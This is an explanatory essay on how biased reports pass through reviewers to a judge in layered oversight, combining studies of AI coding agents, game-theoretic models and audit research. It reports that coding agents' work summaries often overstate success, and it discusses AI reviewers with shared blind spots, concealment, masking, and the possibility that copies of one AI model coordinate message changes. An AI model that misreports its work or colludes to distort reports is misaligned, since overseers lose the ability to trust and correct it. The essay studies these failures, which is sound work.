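# How a reporter's bias survives partial correction in layered AI oversight

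## How a biased report passes through a reviewer to a judge

In layered oversight, one party does some work and reports on it, a second checks the report, and a third decides what to do based on the checked report. Auditors check a company's accounts before investors read them, and referees check a paper before an editor accepts it. AI companies and their customers now oversee AI systems this way, often with another AI system as the checker, because the systems produce more work than people can read. Scalable oversight is researchers' name for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI system. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), one of the field's core gaps is that nobody has verified whether the overseeing AIs are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people want.

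A team asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own, to repair a faulty checkout page. The agent changes the code and reports in a summary that the fault is gone, the tests pass and the page is ready. A second model compares the summary with the code, removes a false claim, and sends the rest to a manager, who decides whether customers get the new page. The coding agent is the reporter, the party that knows most and writes the first account. The second model is the reviewer, which can change, criticise or annotate that account before it reaches the manager. The manager is the judge, who makes the final decision from what has passed through review. Other parties can fill these roles. For example, a company's managers can be the reporter, and an AI system can be the judge.

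Some software development already runs this way. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, counted 248,641 proposed code changes on the hosting site GitHub that an AI agent wrote and an AI agent reviewed. These were 8.8% of the agent-written changes they identified, but their number grew more than a hundredfold between the first and third quarters of 2025. In 208,145 cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. In the earlier research collected in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), people tend to steer or supervise an agent instead of reviewing the code independently.

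So a lot depends on the summary, and summaries are often inaccurate. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). These claims are usually not outright inventions. In one case, an agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done". It had done all of that work, but it had pushed the code to the wrong place, and the change the user had asked for was still missing.

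### Errors that scatter and errors that lean

An agent that reports nine finished tasks sometimes as ten and sometimes as eight makes random errors. Over a hundred summaries, the overcounts and undercounts roughly cancel out, so a manager can plan using the average. An agent that reports nearly finished work as finished has a directional bias, meaning that its errors lean one way on average. Averaging a hundred of its summaries does not reduce that bias.

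Coding agents' errors seem to lean toward overstating success. Of 339 unfaithful claims that Yang and colleagues sorted by type, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. That figure may exaggerate the lean, because the claims came from conversations in which a user objected and the agent conceded the point, and users probably object more readily to a broken promise than to undue modesty. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, avoids this problem by comparing the agents' final reports with the record of their actions, without relying on complaints. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Nine is a small number, but random error is unlikely to produce such a one-sided result.

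The problem does not seem to have gone away as models improved. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the episodes where a developer pushed back. These episodes became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share with inaccurate self-reporting rose.

The usual remedy for unreliable opinions is to collect more of them. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works out how far this helps. Whatever leaning all the judges hold in common passes through an average untouched. The leanings that differ between judges have some variance σ² and some correlation ρ, and when k judges average their scores the variance that remains is

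σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The variance of the panel's average bias shrinks towards zero as the panel grows if the judges' leanings are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but it never falls below σ²ρ if they are correlated. In Arbuzov's example, twelve judges trained so alike that ρ = 0.9 reduce bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while the random part of their error falls to 0.29 of a single judge's. Their verdicts become steadier but hardly less biased, and people tend to mistake steadiness for reliability.

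### One reviewer and a judge who discounts

Suppose the reporter overstates the truth by an amount b. The reviewer removes a share c of that bias, the correction share, and may add a slant a of its own. The judge, who expects reports from this source to lean, subtracts a discount d. Then

final error = (1 − c)b + a − d

The leftover bias is the part that reaches the judge, (1 − c)b + a. A positive final error means the judge rates the work too highly. The values below are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements of any real chain.

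Say the checkout page is 80% complete and the agent reports 90%, so the bias b is 10 points. A manager who reads agents' unreviewed summaries has learned to subtract 8 points, so she believes the page is 82% complete and is off by 2 points.

Suppose a reviewer with c = 0.6 and no slant of its own (a = 0) now corrects the report, so the manager receives a figure of 84%. If the manager subtracts only 1 point because somebody has checked the report, the manager believes 83% and errs by 3 points. This estimate is worse than the one before, even though the reviewer was honest and removed more than half of the bias. If the manager instead subtracts the usual 8 points, the estimate is 76%, an error of −4 points, and the manager may hold back a sound page.

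Review raises the judge's overestimate whenever the discount falls by more than the net amount the reviewer removed, cb − a. In the trusting case, the reviewer removed a net 6 and the manager cut the discount by 7. The right discount would have been 4, but the manager has to know how good the reviewer is to find it, and the report doesn't include that information. A manager who settles on 4 and then gets a reviewer with c = 0.4 is off by 2 again.

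Cancellation is the offsetting of leftover bias by the judge's discount or by an opposite slant. The manager's 8-point discount cancelled most of the unreviewed 10 points. A reviewer with a = −4 would have cancelled the remaining 4 without the manager's help. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer with such an opposite slant. GPT-4.1, given organised but unchecked notes on another agent's code changes, caught 91% of the defective changes in a development set of 32 cases but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. Such harshness can bring the average error to zero without showing the judge which claims are false. Similarly, taking 8 points off every report corrects the average but doesn't fix any of the code.

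Some evidence suggests that c is well below 1. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 agent-written code changes, 55 of which were plausible but wrong. The share of wrong changes they caught ranged from 0.22 in the worst setting to 0.55 in the best. The reviewers didn't see the agent's own account of the code, so the study measures how well they catch bad work and only indirectly how well they correct a flattering summary. The results may also somewhat understate the models' performance, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have called for the behaviour that the failing test checks.

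### Several reviewers in a row

A reviewer with c = 0.6 leaves 40% of the bias in place, and adding more reviewers can reduce it further. Three such reviewers in sequence would reduce a bias of 10 to 4, then 1.6, then 0.64, provided that each reviewer can detect every part of the bias.

Now suppose that five of the ten points of bias lie in a shared blind spot, a kind of error that several layers miss for the same reason. For example, all three reviewers might take a passing test as proof that the feature works. Each reviewer removes 60% of the bias it can see and none of the rest, so the total falls to 7, then 5.8, then 5.32. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot cannot bring it below 5.

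How much do AI reviewers' misses overlap in practice? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models to judge the same fixed claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between those errors is ρ, then the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

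If two reviewers each miss 40% and their errors are unrelated, they jointly miss 16%, which gives the fall from 10 to 1.6 above. With ρ = 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between models' yes-or-no verdicts, they jointly miss 22%. With ρ = 1, they jointly miss 40%, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

At 22%, a second reviewer is still well worth having, but other measurements are less encouraging. When Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts off the models' internal activations, disagreement with a second model exposed only about two-fifths of the better model's errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence bears on another, and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas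 independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

These figures don't measure directional bias, since two models can err on the same item in different ways. Forecasting errors have a sign, so they can show directional bias more directly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among the errors of three well-known models on 568 questions, which means that the models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction.

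One explanation, from *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), is that a writing model and a reviewing model from the same family share architecture, training text and reward signal. Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a reviewer from another family, as this explanation suggests, helped only slightly. With one method of reading the models' activations, it lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the study's data, the reviewer's accuracy mattered more than whether it came from another family.

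Reviewers can also add bias, as well as fail to remove it. In the earlier case where all the bias is detectable, suppose each reviewer adds a slant of 1 in the reporter's favour, perhaps by making hesitant wording confident. The bias then falls from 10 to 5, then 3, then 2.2, and levels off near 1.7, where each reviewer adds as much as it removes. This level is a/c, the slant added divided by the fraction removed, here 1/0.6.

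When the same chain starts with a perfectly honest report (b = 0), the bias rises to 1, then 1.4, then 1.56, approaching the same limit of 1.7. This is compounding, the growth of directional bias from one layer to the next, and it occurs whenever the incoming bias is smaller than a/c. That threshold is high when reviewers are weak and biased. If c = 0.1 and a = 2, a report that starts 10 points too favorable is 11 points too favorable after the first reviewer and 11.9 after the second, and the bias keeps rising towards 20. Whether more layers help therefore depends on how biased the report was to begin with.

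### Fewer slanted claims, and harder ones to spot

Some slanted claims are harder to notice than others, but the formula treats bias as a single quantity, with a point of leftover bias as easy to notice as a point of the original. "All tests pass" is easy to refute when the log shows a failure, while "The page handles refunds" is much harder to refute if the page handles all refunds except partial ones. Guo and colleagues deliberately created such gaps by deleting one necessary piece from a correct code change. With automatically gathered evidence, their reviewers caught missing imports, where the program refers to something it never loaded, but only 27% of the cases where a branch of the logic was missing and the code still ran. AI models acting as judges also catch some kinds of error more reliably than others.

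Suppose, as an illustration, that a batch of reports contains 100 slanted claims, 60 crude and 40 subtle. The judge spots 80% of crude claims and 10% of subtle ones. A reviewer with the same strengths as the judge removes 54 crude claims and 4 subtle ones before the judge sees the reports.

| | Claims without review | Judge catches | Judge misses | Claims after review | Judge catches | Judge misses |
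|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 60 | 48 | 12 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Subtle | 40 | 4 | 36 | 36 | 3.6 | 32.4 |
| All | 100 | 52 | 48 | 42 | 8.4 | 33.6 |

Review reduces the number of slanted claims that get past the judge from 48 to about 34. But the judge's hit rate drops from 52% to 20%, even though the judge is just as likely as before to catch each kind of claim. The rate drops because the reviewer removed the claims the judge would have caught and left the ones the judge tends to miss. Arbuzov lists a related effect in automatic classifiers that screen in stages, where the cases that survive each screen are harder to tell apart than those that entered it.

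Concealment is this fall in the judge's chance of noticing the bias that remains, even if there is less of it. It leads the judge to discount the report too little, because a report with few visible errors looks clean. A judge who has learned from unreviewed reports that they catch about half of the errors, and who now catches 8, will reasonably conclude that about 8 more got through, when the true number is 34.

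A judge who stopped checking reviewed reports altogether would miss all 42 remaining claims, fewer than the 48 missed with no reviewer. This is only because the reviewer removes 58 claims, more than the 52 the judge would catch alone. If the reviewer removed 40, a judge who stopped checking would miss 60, and would do better checking the reports alone.

Review can also hide how weak the reporter is. Azevedo (2026) calls this masking in *Minimal Oversight* and gives an example. An agent gets two-thirds of its tasks right and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so 90% of the final output is correct. Anyone who rates the agent by the corrected output will think it 35% more competent than it is (0.90 divided by 0.667 is 1.35), and may therefore decide that it no longer needs a reviewer.

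## Advice passed through interested intermediaries: what game theory predicts

In the checkout examples, the manager goes wrong by discounting a report too much or too little. Game theorists usually start instead with a judge who knows how biased every party is and draws the right conclusion from each message, and they assume the other parties know this. Under these assumptions, bias still leaves the judge with less information, but it doesn't push the judge's estimates to one side.

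### Advice that the judge cannot check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, set out the standard model. A reporter sees the truth and sends a message to a judge, who reads it and acts. The two want different actions. Economists call this cheap talk, because sending the message does not directly affect the reporter's payoff and the judge cannot verify it.

Suppose the truth is the share of the checkout page that works, and that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The manager picks an estimate, and the manager's loss is the squared distance between that estimate and the truth. The coding agent does best when the estimate is 0.05 above the truth, so its bias b is 0.05. Its loss is the squared distance between the estimate and that higher value.

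The manager cannot take exact figures at face value here. If it believed every number, an agent with a page at 0.60 would report 0.65. The manager knows this and subtracts 0.05, so the agent would have to report 0.70 for the manager to arrive at 0.65, and the exaggeration has no natural stopping point. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, a state in which no party gains by changing only its own behaviour, the reporter in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

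Vague categories remain credible because they allow only large exaggerations. An agent whose page is at 0.05 wants the manager to believe 0.10. If the next category up makes the manager believe 0.30, exaggerating overshoots, and the agent does better by choosing the true category.

An agent whose page sits on the boundary between two categories must be indifferent between them, so its target must lie halfway between the manager's estimates for the two. The manager's best estimate for a category is its midpoint. Together, these conditions make each interval 4b wider than the one below it, here 0.2. At most three such intervals fit between 0 and 1. Their widths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, and the manager's estimates are 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. Coarser equilibria also exist, including one where the manager ignores the agent, but the three-interval equilibrium is best for both parties.

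The manager's estimates average 0.5, which matches the true average. In the earlier formula, the discount always equals the leftover bias, so the final error averages zero. But the manager can no longer tell a half-finished page from one that is 95% finished, because both fall in the top interval and get an estimate of 0.733. The expected squared loss is about 0.016, or a typical error of 0.13.

The agent gains nothing from its bias. Its expected loss is the manager's loss plus b², or about 0.018. If it could commit to reporting the exact truth, it would lose only 0.0025.

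### Adding an intermediary

*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) puts a chain of intermediaries between the reporter and the judge. Each intermediary is a reviewer that sees only the message it receives, can send on any message it likes, and has its own bias about the judge's final action. If everyone uses pure strategies, meaning that nobody acts at random, an outcome that direct advice can produce survives the chain only if each intermediary is willing to pass on every message unchanged.

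An intermediary with a bias of 0.15 that receives the message "low" expects the truth to be 0.067, so it wants the manager to estimate 0.217. That is closer to 0.3, the manager's estimate after "middle", than to 0.067, so the intermediary changes the message to "middle". The manager foresees this, and the three-interval equilibrium no longer holds. An intermediary passes on every message faithfully only if its bias is at most half the smallest gap between the manager's estimates. Here the smallest gap is 0.233, so the limit is about 0.117.

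The manager can't solve the problem by merging the two lower categories and leaving the upper one unchanged. With only two categories, an agent just below the old boundary of 0.467 would now prefer to say "high". The boundary therefore moves down to 0.4, which gives estimates of 0.2 and 0.7. These are far enough apart that an intermediary with a bias of up to 0.25 will pass them on.

| Intermediary's bias, in either direction | What reaches the judge | Expected squared loss | Typical error |
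|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.117 | Three intervals | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 0.117 to 0.25 | Two intervals | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| Above 0.25 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.29 |

An intermediary biased in the other direction is just as harmful. With a bias of −0.15, it changes "middle" to "low" instead of "low" to "middle", and again only two intervals remain. In the earlier arithmetic, the reviewer's slant of −4 offset the agent's optimism. The intermediary's pessimism doesn't help here because this manager has already corrected for that optimism.

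Small biases don't add up either. Ten intermediaries in a row, each with a bias of 0.1, would pass on all three intervals, because each one compares only its own bias with the limit. The most biased intermediary determines what gets through. Ambrus and colleagues prove that, in pure-strategy equilibria, the order of the intermediaries doesn't matter and adding more of them can never improve the judge's information. But these intermediaries know only what is in the message they receive, so a reviewer that can read the code or the test logs might well add something.

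The arrangement of the reviewers can matter more than their number. In the *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011), Ambrus and colleagues give an example with a reporter whose bias is 0.1 and two intermediaries whose biases are both 0.8. In a chain, either intermediary would block all information. If the reporter instead writes to both, and each reports to the judge separately, the judge can learn as much as from the reporter directly. A judge who receives conflicting messages acts as if the truth were 0, which is a bad outcome for both intermediaries, so neither gains by changing its message alone. They would gain if both made the same change, and two copies of the same AI model might do that without any agreement.

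### When an unpredictable intermediary helps

All of these pure-strategy results can fail in mixed equilibria, where an intermediary sometimes chooses between messages at random. In a worked example using the formulas in the appendix, the agent has a bias of 0.3. This is too large for direct advice to carry any information, so the manager estimates 0.5 every time and has an expected loss of 0.083.

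If an intermediary with a bias of −0.1 is added, there is an equilibrium in which the agent says "low" when the truth is below 0.2 and "high" otherwise. The intermediary passes on every "low" but changes "high" to "low" 37.5% of the time. The manager estimates 0.4 after "low" and 0.6 after "high", and the expected loss falls to 0.073.

Corrupting the messages makes them more useful because it changes what the agent is willing to admit. An agent whose page is at 0.15 but who wants the manager to believe 0.45 would never say "low" if it were always accurate, because the manager would then estimate 0.1. When the intermediary relabels some good pages as "low", the manager's estimate after hearing "low" rises to 0.4, which is close to what this agent wants. The extra information the agent reveals outweighs what the intermediary destroys. This differs from cancellation, since the manager's average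 error is zero with or without the intermediary.

In the same type of equilibrium, an intermediary with a bias of −0.133 reduces the judge's loss further, to 0.070, the lowest any intermediary can achieve. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives a formula, due to Goltsman and colleagues, for the judge's loss under the best neutral mediator, whose rules are designed to serve the judge. When the reporter's bias b is at most one half, the loss is b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.070 for b = 0.3. Ivanov (2010) proved in *Communication via a strategic mediator* that, whatever the reporter's bias, some self-interested intermediary does as well as the best neutral one.

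Such an intermediary may be hard to find. In the example, the benefit disappears if the intermediary's bias is weaker than −0.067 or stronger than −0.2. There is also little to gain when the reporter is only slightly biased. For the agent with b = 0.05, even the best possible mediator would reduce the loss only from 0.0159 to 0.0158.

Mixing can also make things worse. When the agent whose bias is 0.05 reports through an intermediary whose bias is 0.2 in the same direction, one equilibrium is the two-interval one from the table, where the manager's loss is 0.023. In another, the intermediary changes 58% of "low" messages to "high", and the manager's loss is 0.066. The theory doesn't determine which one real parties would reach.

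These effects don't require anyone to randomize deliberately. Ambrus and colleagues show that mixed equilibria closely resemble what happens when the other players are slightly unsure of the intermediary's bias. The intermediary then acts predictably given its own preferences, but its behavior looks random to the others. Laboratory results are divided. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) describes one experiment in which the information lost to an intermediary's noise could outweigh the gain from more truthful senders, and a later one by Blume, Lai and Lim in which mediation left receivers better off.

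### Disclosure rules fixed in advance

Much of the loss in cheap talk arises because the parties can't commit to how they will act. Even the intermediary with a bias of 0.15 is worse off when the number of intervals falls from three to two, because its expected loss equals the manager's plus a constant. It would do better if it could credibly promise to pass messages on unchanged.

In models of Bayesian persuasion, before anyone learns the truth, each party commits to a rule for what it will disclose, and later parties see that rule. Intermediaries can withhold what they receive or make it less precise, but they can't add information. An automated reviewer with published filtering rules that its operator cannot secretly change would come fairly close to this kind of commitment.

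Mahzoon (2022), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, studies a chain of such parties and gets the sharpest results when the judge has only two options. Suppose that 70% of checkout pages are sound, and that the manager blocks a page if it is at least as likely to be faulty as sound. The reporter is now a rival team that wants every page blocked. Its best rule is to warn about every faulty page and an equal number of sound ones. A page with a warning then has a 50% chance of being faulty, which is just enough for the manager to block it. The manager therefore blocks 60% of pages, half of them wrongly, and this 30% error rate is the same as if the manager had approved every page unread.

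In the next case, a lenient reviewer sits between the rival team and the manager and prefers to approve any page with more than a 20% chance of being sound. This reviewer would suppress a warning that is as likely to be wrong as right, so the team has to make its warnings more accurate to get them through. Its best rule now flags every faulty page, plus one sound page for every four faulty ones. The manager's error rate falls from 30% to 7.5%. The reviewer's opposite bias does help here, because the reviewer can refuse to pass on weak claims and the team knows it.

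How much the manager learns depends on where the reviewer sits in the chain. If someone who wants every page blocked sits between the reviewer and the manager, they can add false warnings until a page with a warning is again as likely to be sound as faulty. The reviewer foresees this and passes on no information, so the manager approves everything. Mahzoon finds that in these two-option games a few pivotal intermediaries determine how much information gets through, however long the chain is. A judge who can appoint the last intermediary should therefore choose one whose preferences make it pivotal. If everyone wants the decision to follow the truth and they differ only in how much evidence they demand, a judge who must approve or reject pages that are either sound or faulty learns everything.

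Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022) study a similar chain from the reporter's side in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*. The reporter never does better with a single intermediary than by communicating directly. Adding a second intermediary can leave the reporter better off than having only one, because the first may pass information on intact if it expects that blurring the message would prompt the second to blur it further. So a reviewer's effect can depend on who reviews after it, even when that later reviewer changes nothing.

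### When the judge gets the bias wrong

Everything so far assumes that the judge knows each party's bias and reasons without error. The first assumption matters a great deal. In the cheap talk case, with the agent's bias at 0.05 and the intermediary's at 0.15, suppose that the manager and the agent both believe the intermediary is neutral. The agent then uses the three categories, the intermediary changes every "low" to "middle", and the manager takes "middle" at face value.

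The manager's expected squared loss is 0.023, almost the same as when the manager knew about the intermediary. But the estimates are now too high by 0.031 on average, so what had been a loss of information is again a directional bias. If the intermediary leans the other way by 0.15, the estimates are too low by 0.078 on average and the loss is 0.034. This is because the manager has already discounted the report for the agent's optimism, and the intermediary's hidden pessimism lowers it again.

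People reason less well than the judge in the theory, even about biases they know of. In the experiments that *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises, senders reveal more than the theory predicts, while receivers sometimes give biased messages too much weight and sometimes too little. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites research in which receivers trusted messages too much despite knowing the sender's incentives.

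AI reporters depart from the theory too, at least in a simple version of the game. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the truth, a bias between 0 and 0.12, and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. Unless prompted to use intervals, the models stated the truth plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Such a report loses no information, because a judge who knows the bias can subtract it. The earlier formula therefore describes these models better than Crawford and Sobel's intervals do, and cancellation can work as it did under that formula.

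This may not hold where vagueness helps the sender. The receiver in the study was a statistical program that had learned from the models' messages how their numbers related to the truth, so being vague could only hurt the sender. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did not test the models against a judge who could be misled. Some of the models could produce the equilibrium when given a hint. When told the number of intervals, GPT-5.5 stated a correct interval in 65 to 80% of its messages and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 84 to 99%.

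A reporter can also exploit an intermediary without being vague. *Peddling Influence through Intermediaries* (Li 2010) models a judge who does not know whether the reporter or the intermediary is biased. In this model, a biased reporter is less truthful when the intermediary may share its bias, because the two split the blame if the report turns out to be false.

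## Company accounts: managers, auditors and investors

Company accounts reach investors through a similar chain, which researchers have studied for decades. Managers write the accounts, an outside auditor checks them and can press for changes, and investors decide what the company is worth. Managers often gain from making the company look profitable, because their pay may depend on the share price or on reported profit. Unlike the intermediaries in cheap talk, who see only the message they receive, auditors can look at invoices, contracts and bank records. When auditors find an error, they propose an adjustment, which is a correction to a particular figure. The adjustments leave a record of how far and in which direction the review moved the report.

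### What auditors take out

Kinney and Martin (1994), in *Does Auditing Reduce Bias in Financial-Reporting*, pooled nine data sets of adjustments from more than 1,500 audits, covering 15 years and including clients of all six of the largest accounting firms of the time. The adjustments overwhelmingly lowered profits and net assets. On average, a company's adjustments totaled two to eight times the smallest material error, meaning the smallest error that would seriously mislead someone relying on the accounts. If that threshold were $1 million, the adjustments would average $2 million to $8 million.

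If managers only made random mistakes, audit adjustments would raise profits about as often as they lower them. So the unaudited accounts were biased upward, and the audits removed at least part of that bias. The adjustments may exaggerate the bias somewhat, because auditors have more reason to look for overstated profits than for understated ones. *The Interrelation between Audit Quality and Managerial Reporting Choices* (Patterson, Smith and Tiras, 2018) notes that auditors typically face no legal penalty for missing an understatement.

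In the earlier formula, adjustments measure cb, the bias the reviewer removed, not how much there was to begin with. An auditor who removes $4 million of bias may have found nearly all of it or only a third.

### What auditors let through

To learn about the rest, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked auditors about cases where they had seen bias and had to decide what to do. The 253 auditors, all from one large firm, described 515 occasions on which they believed a client was trying to manage its earnings, that is, to steer reported profit away from the true figure. Yim (2013), in *Mixture and Continuous ‘Discontinuity’ Hypotheses*, gives the breakdown:

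| What the auditor did | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Required an adjustment | 44% |
| Let it through because the client had shown that it complied with the accounting rules | 21% |
| Let it through for lack of convincing evidence that the client was wrong | 17% |
| Let it through for another reason, usually that the amount was too small to matter | 18% |

Managers tried more often to raise the current year's profit than to lower it, and auditors were more likely to reverse attempts to raise it. Auditors were also more likely to require an adjustment when they considered the amount material or when the client was small. Large clients seem to get more leeway, perhaps because losing one would hurt the auditor more.

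Nelson and colleagues found that managers were more likely to make two types of attempt, and that auditors were less likely to adjust them. In the first, managers arranged a transaction to satisfy a precise rule. For example, if a rule treats a lease as a purchase once the payments reach 90% of the asset's value, a manager who wants to keep the purchase off the books can write the lease at 89%, and the auditor has no rule to cite against it. In the second, the rule was vague and the manager made a favourable judgement call. Both types are close to concealment, since an investor reading the audited accounts has even less information than the auditor did.

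The 44% counts attempts rather than dollars, so it is not a correction share. Auditors were more likely to adjust the material attempts, so they may have removed more than 44% of the money. But they can't recall attempts they never noticed, and they may remember the cases where they stood firm better than those where they gave way. They may also have been wrong about what some clients intended. The true share could therefore be well above or below 44%.

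Attempts to lower profit, which auditors reversed less often, can also mislead investors. Managers can overestimate this year's costs, such as product returns, and use the surplus to raise profit in a later bad year. The errors cancel over the whole period, but an investor who looks at the bad year sees a healthy company.

Insisting on an adjustment is also costly for the auditor. Yim mentions negotiations that can take weeks or months, research to support the demand, and strain on the client relationship. In Yim's model, the auditor knows the size of the manipulation, a, and removes it only if insisting costs no more than the expected liability for letting it stand, ka²/2, where k scales the liability. The manager knows the distribution of the auditor's cost but not its actual value.

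Suppose that the cost of insisting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, that the liability for a manipulation of size a is a² (k = 2), and that the manager wants as much of the manipulation as possible to survive on average. The manager's best choice is then 10, which creates a liability of 100, so the auditor removes the manipulation one time in three. If the courts make the liability four times as heavy, the manager's best choice falls to 5. The liability is again 100, and the auditor still removes the manipulation one time in three. The average surviving bias halves, from 6.7 to 3.3, entirely because the manager attempts less. A researcher who looked only at how often auditors require adjustments would miss this improvement.

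### Corrections that managers decline

Managers prepare the accounts, and they can waive an adjustment the auditor proposes, leaving the error in place, if the auditor is willing to sign anyway. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, in *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, studied how often this happens in audits that the US audit regulator had inspected. Dunshee (2020), in *Blockchain & Internal Control*, quotes figures from an earlier version of the paper, which covered 3,144 audits. Auditors detected misstatements in at least 80% of the unaudited reports. Management corrected all of them about 12% of the time and waived every proposed adjustment about half the time.

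Many of these errors were probably small, but a manager who chooses which small errors to correct can turn random error into directional bias. Suppose an auditor finds ten errors of $100,000 each, five that overstate profit and five that understate it. Total profit is correct before the review because the errors cancel. If the manager corrects the five understatements and waives the other five corrections as too small to matter, the company's profit ends up $500,000 too high, even though the auditor's work was honest and accurate. An auditor who adds up the waived items would notice, but might still let them pass if the total is below the materiality threshold.

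There is some evidence that managers do choose this way. Choudhary and colleagues found that waivers were linked to incentives to meet or beat earnings targets and to material misstatements in the accounts. The auditors seem to have noticed the risk, because after a year with waivers they put in more effort, charged higher fees and proposed more adjustments.

Investors usually can't react in the same way, because they don't see which corrections managers declined. They learned of some when a US accounting bulletin, SAB 108, led companies to disclose misstatements left uncorrected in earlier years. According to *Investors' Response to Revelations of Prior Uncorrected Misstatements*, investors reacted negatively, and the reaction was associated with whether the company's current auditor had originally waived the error. If investors had already discounted the accounts for hidden errors, the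 news should have had little effect on average. The link suggests that investors also revised their trust in the auditor.

### Why investors can't subtract the bias exactly

Investors who know that managers exaggerate still can't simply reverse the exaggeration, because some managers care more about the share price than others. Unlike the judges in the previous section, these investors know how biased managers are on average but not how biased a particular manager is. Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) built the standard model of this problem, and Nguyen (2015) sets it out in *Reporting Bias*.

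The manager sees the company's earnings e and reports r = e + b, choosing the bias b. The manager's payoff is xP − cb²/2, where P is the share price, c is the cost of biasing the report, and x is how much the manager wants a high price. Investors know c, but only the manager knows x. (Here c is a cost, not the correction share.) The manager's best choice is

b = (β/c)x

where β is the amount by which the price rises for each extra dollar of reported earnings. Investors set the price at β times the difference between the report and the report they would expect from an average company, given the average bias. If the manager sees the company's value exactly, then

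β = σ² / (σ² + (β/c)²σₓ²)

where σ² is the variance of the company's value and σₓ² is the variance of managers' motives. If investors know the motive (σₓ² = 0), β is 1 and they subtract the bias exactly. The less they know about it, the less the price responds to the report.

Suppose that values and earnings are in millions of dollars, measured from what investors expected, with σ² = 1 and c = 1. If managers' motives x have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, then β is 0.5 and the average manager exaggerates by 1. One manager, who has no interest in the share price (x = 0), runs a company that earned 1 more than expected and reports exactly that. Another, who wants a high price (x = 4), runs a company that earned 1 less than expected and adds 2, so this manager also reports 1. Investors subtract the average bias of 1 from each report and price both companies as if they had performed exactly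 as expected. The first company is therefore underpriced by 1 and the second is overpriced by 1.

The investors' discount removes the directional bias but leaves random error, so the price is right on average but wrong for most companies. In the example, half of investors' original uncertainty about a company's value remains after they read the report. Managers' average gain from being able to exaggerate, across all types, is zero here, and it would be negative if their motives varied less around the same average.

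Heavier penalties for bias help in this model. If c doubles to 2, the average exaggeration falls from 1 to 0.68 and β rises from 0.5 to 0.68, so investors learn more from each report.

That conclusion can change once somebody reviews the report. *Reporting Bias with an Audit Committee* (Caskey, Nagar and Petacchi, 2010) describes a manager who reports privately to an audit committee, a group of board members who oversee the accounts. After its own inquiries, the committee tries to remove the manager's bias and publishes a modified report with a bias of its own. Investors then have to allow for both biases. The paper shows that increasing penalties can sometimes make reporting worse under this arrangement.

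A penalty could backfire by making the committee less careful. Suppose a penalty cuts the manager's bias from 10 to 7, and the committee, expecting cleaner accounts, checks them less closely and removes 40% of the bias instead of 60%. The leftover bias rises from 4 to 4.2, not counting any bias the committee adds.

### Auditors who check less when managers improve

Patterson and colleagues analyse this reaction in full for an outside auditor. In their model, the players move in this order:

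1. The manager privately learns the true earnings π and publishes a report r. The manager also has a private trait ε, which describes how little the penalty for bias bothers them. Overstating costs the manager (q/2)(r − π − ε)², so a manager with ε = 0.3 would overstate by 0.3 even with nothing to gain. The manager's benefit is τ times the share price.
2. The auditor sees the report and chooses δ, the probability of finding the bias. Checking costs the auditor kδ²/2. If the auditor finds nothing, the expected liability is L times the overstatement that the auditor believes the report contains. The fee doesn't depend on δ, because auditing standards forbid contingent fees.
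3. If the auditor finds the bias, investors learn the true earnings and set the price at π. Otherwise they set it at their best estimate of π given the report.

The auditor does best by setting δ at L/k times the overstatement they expect, so they work harder when they suspect more bias, when missing it would cost them more, or when checking costs less.

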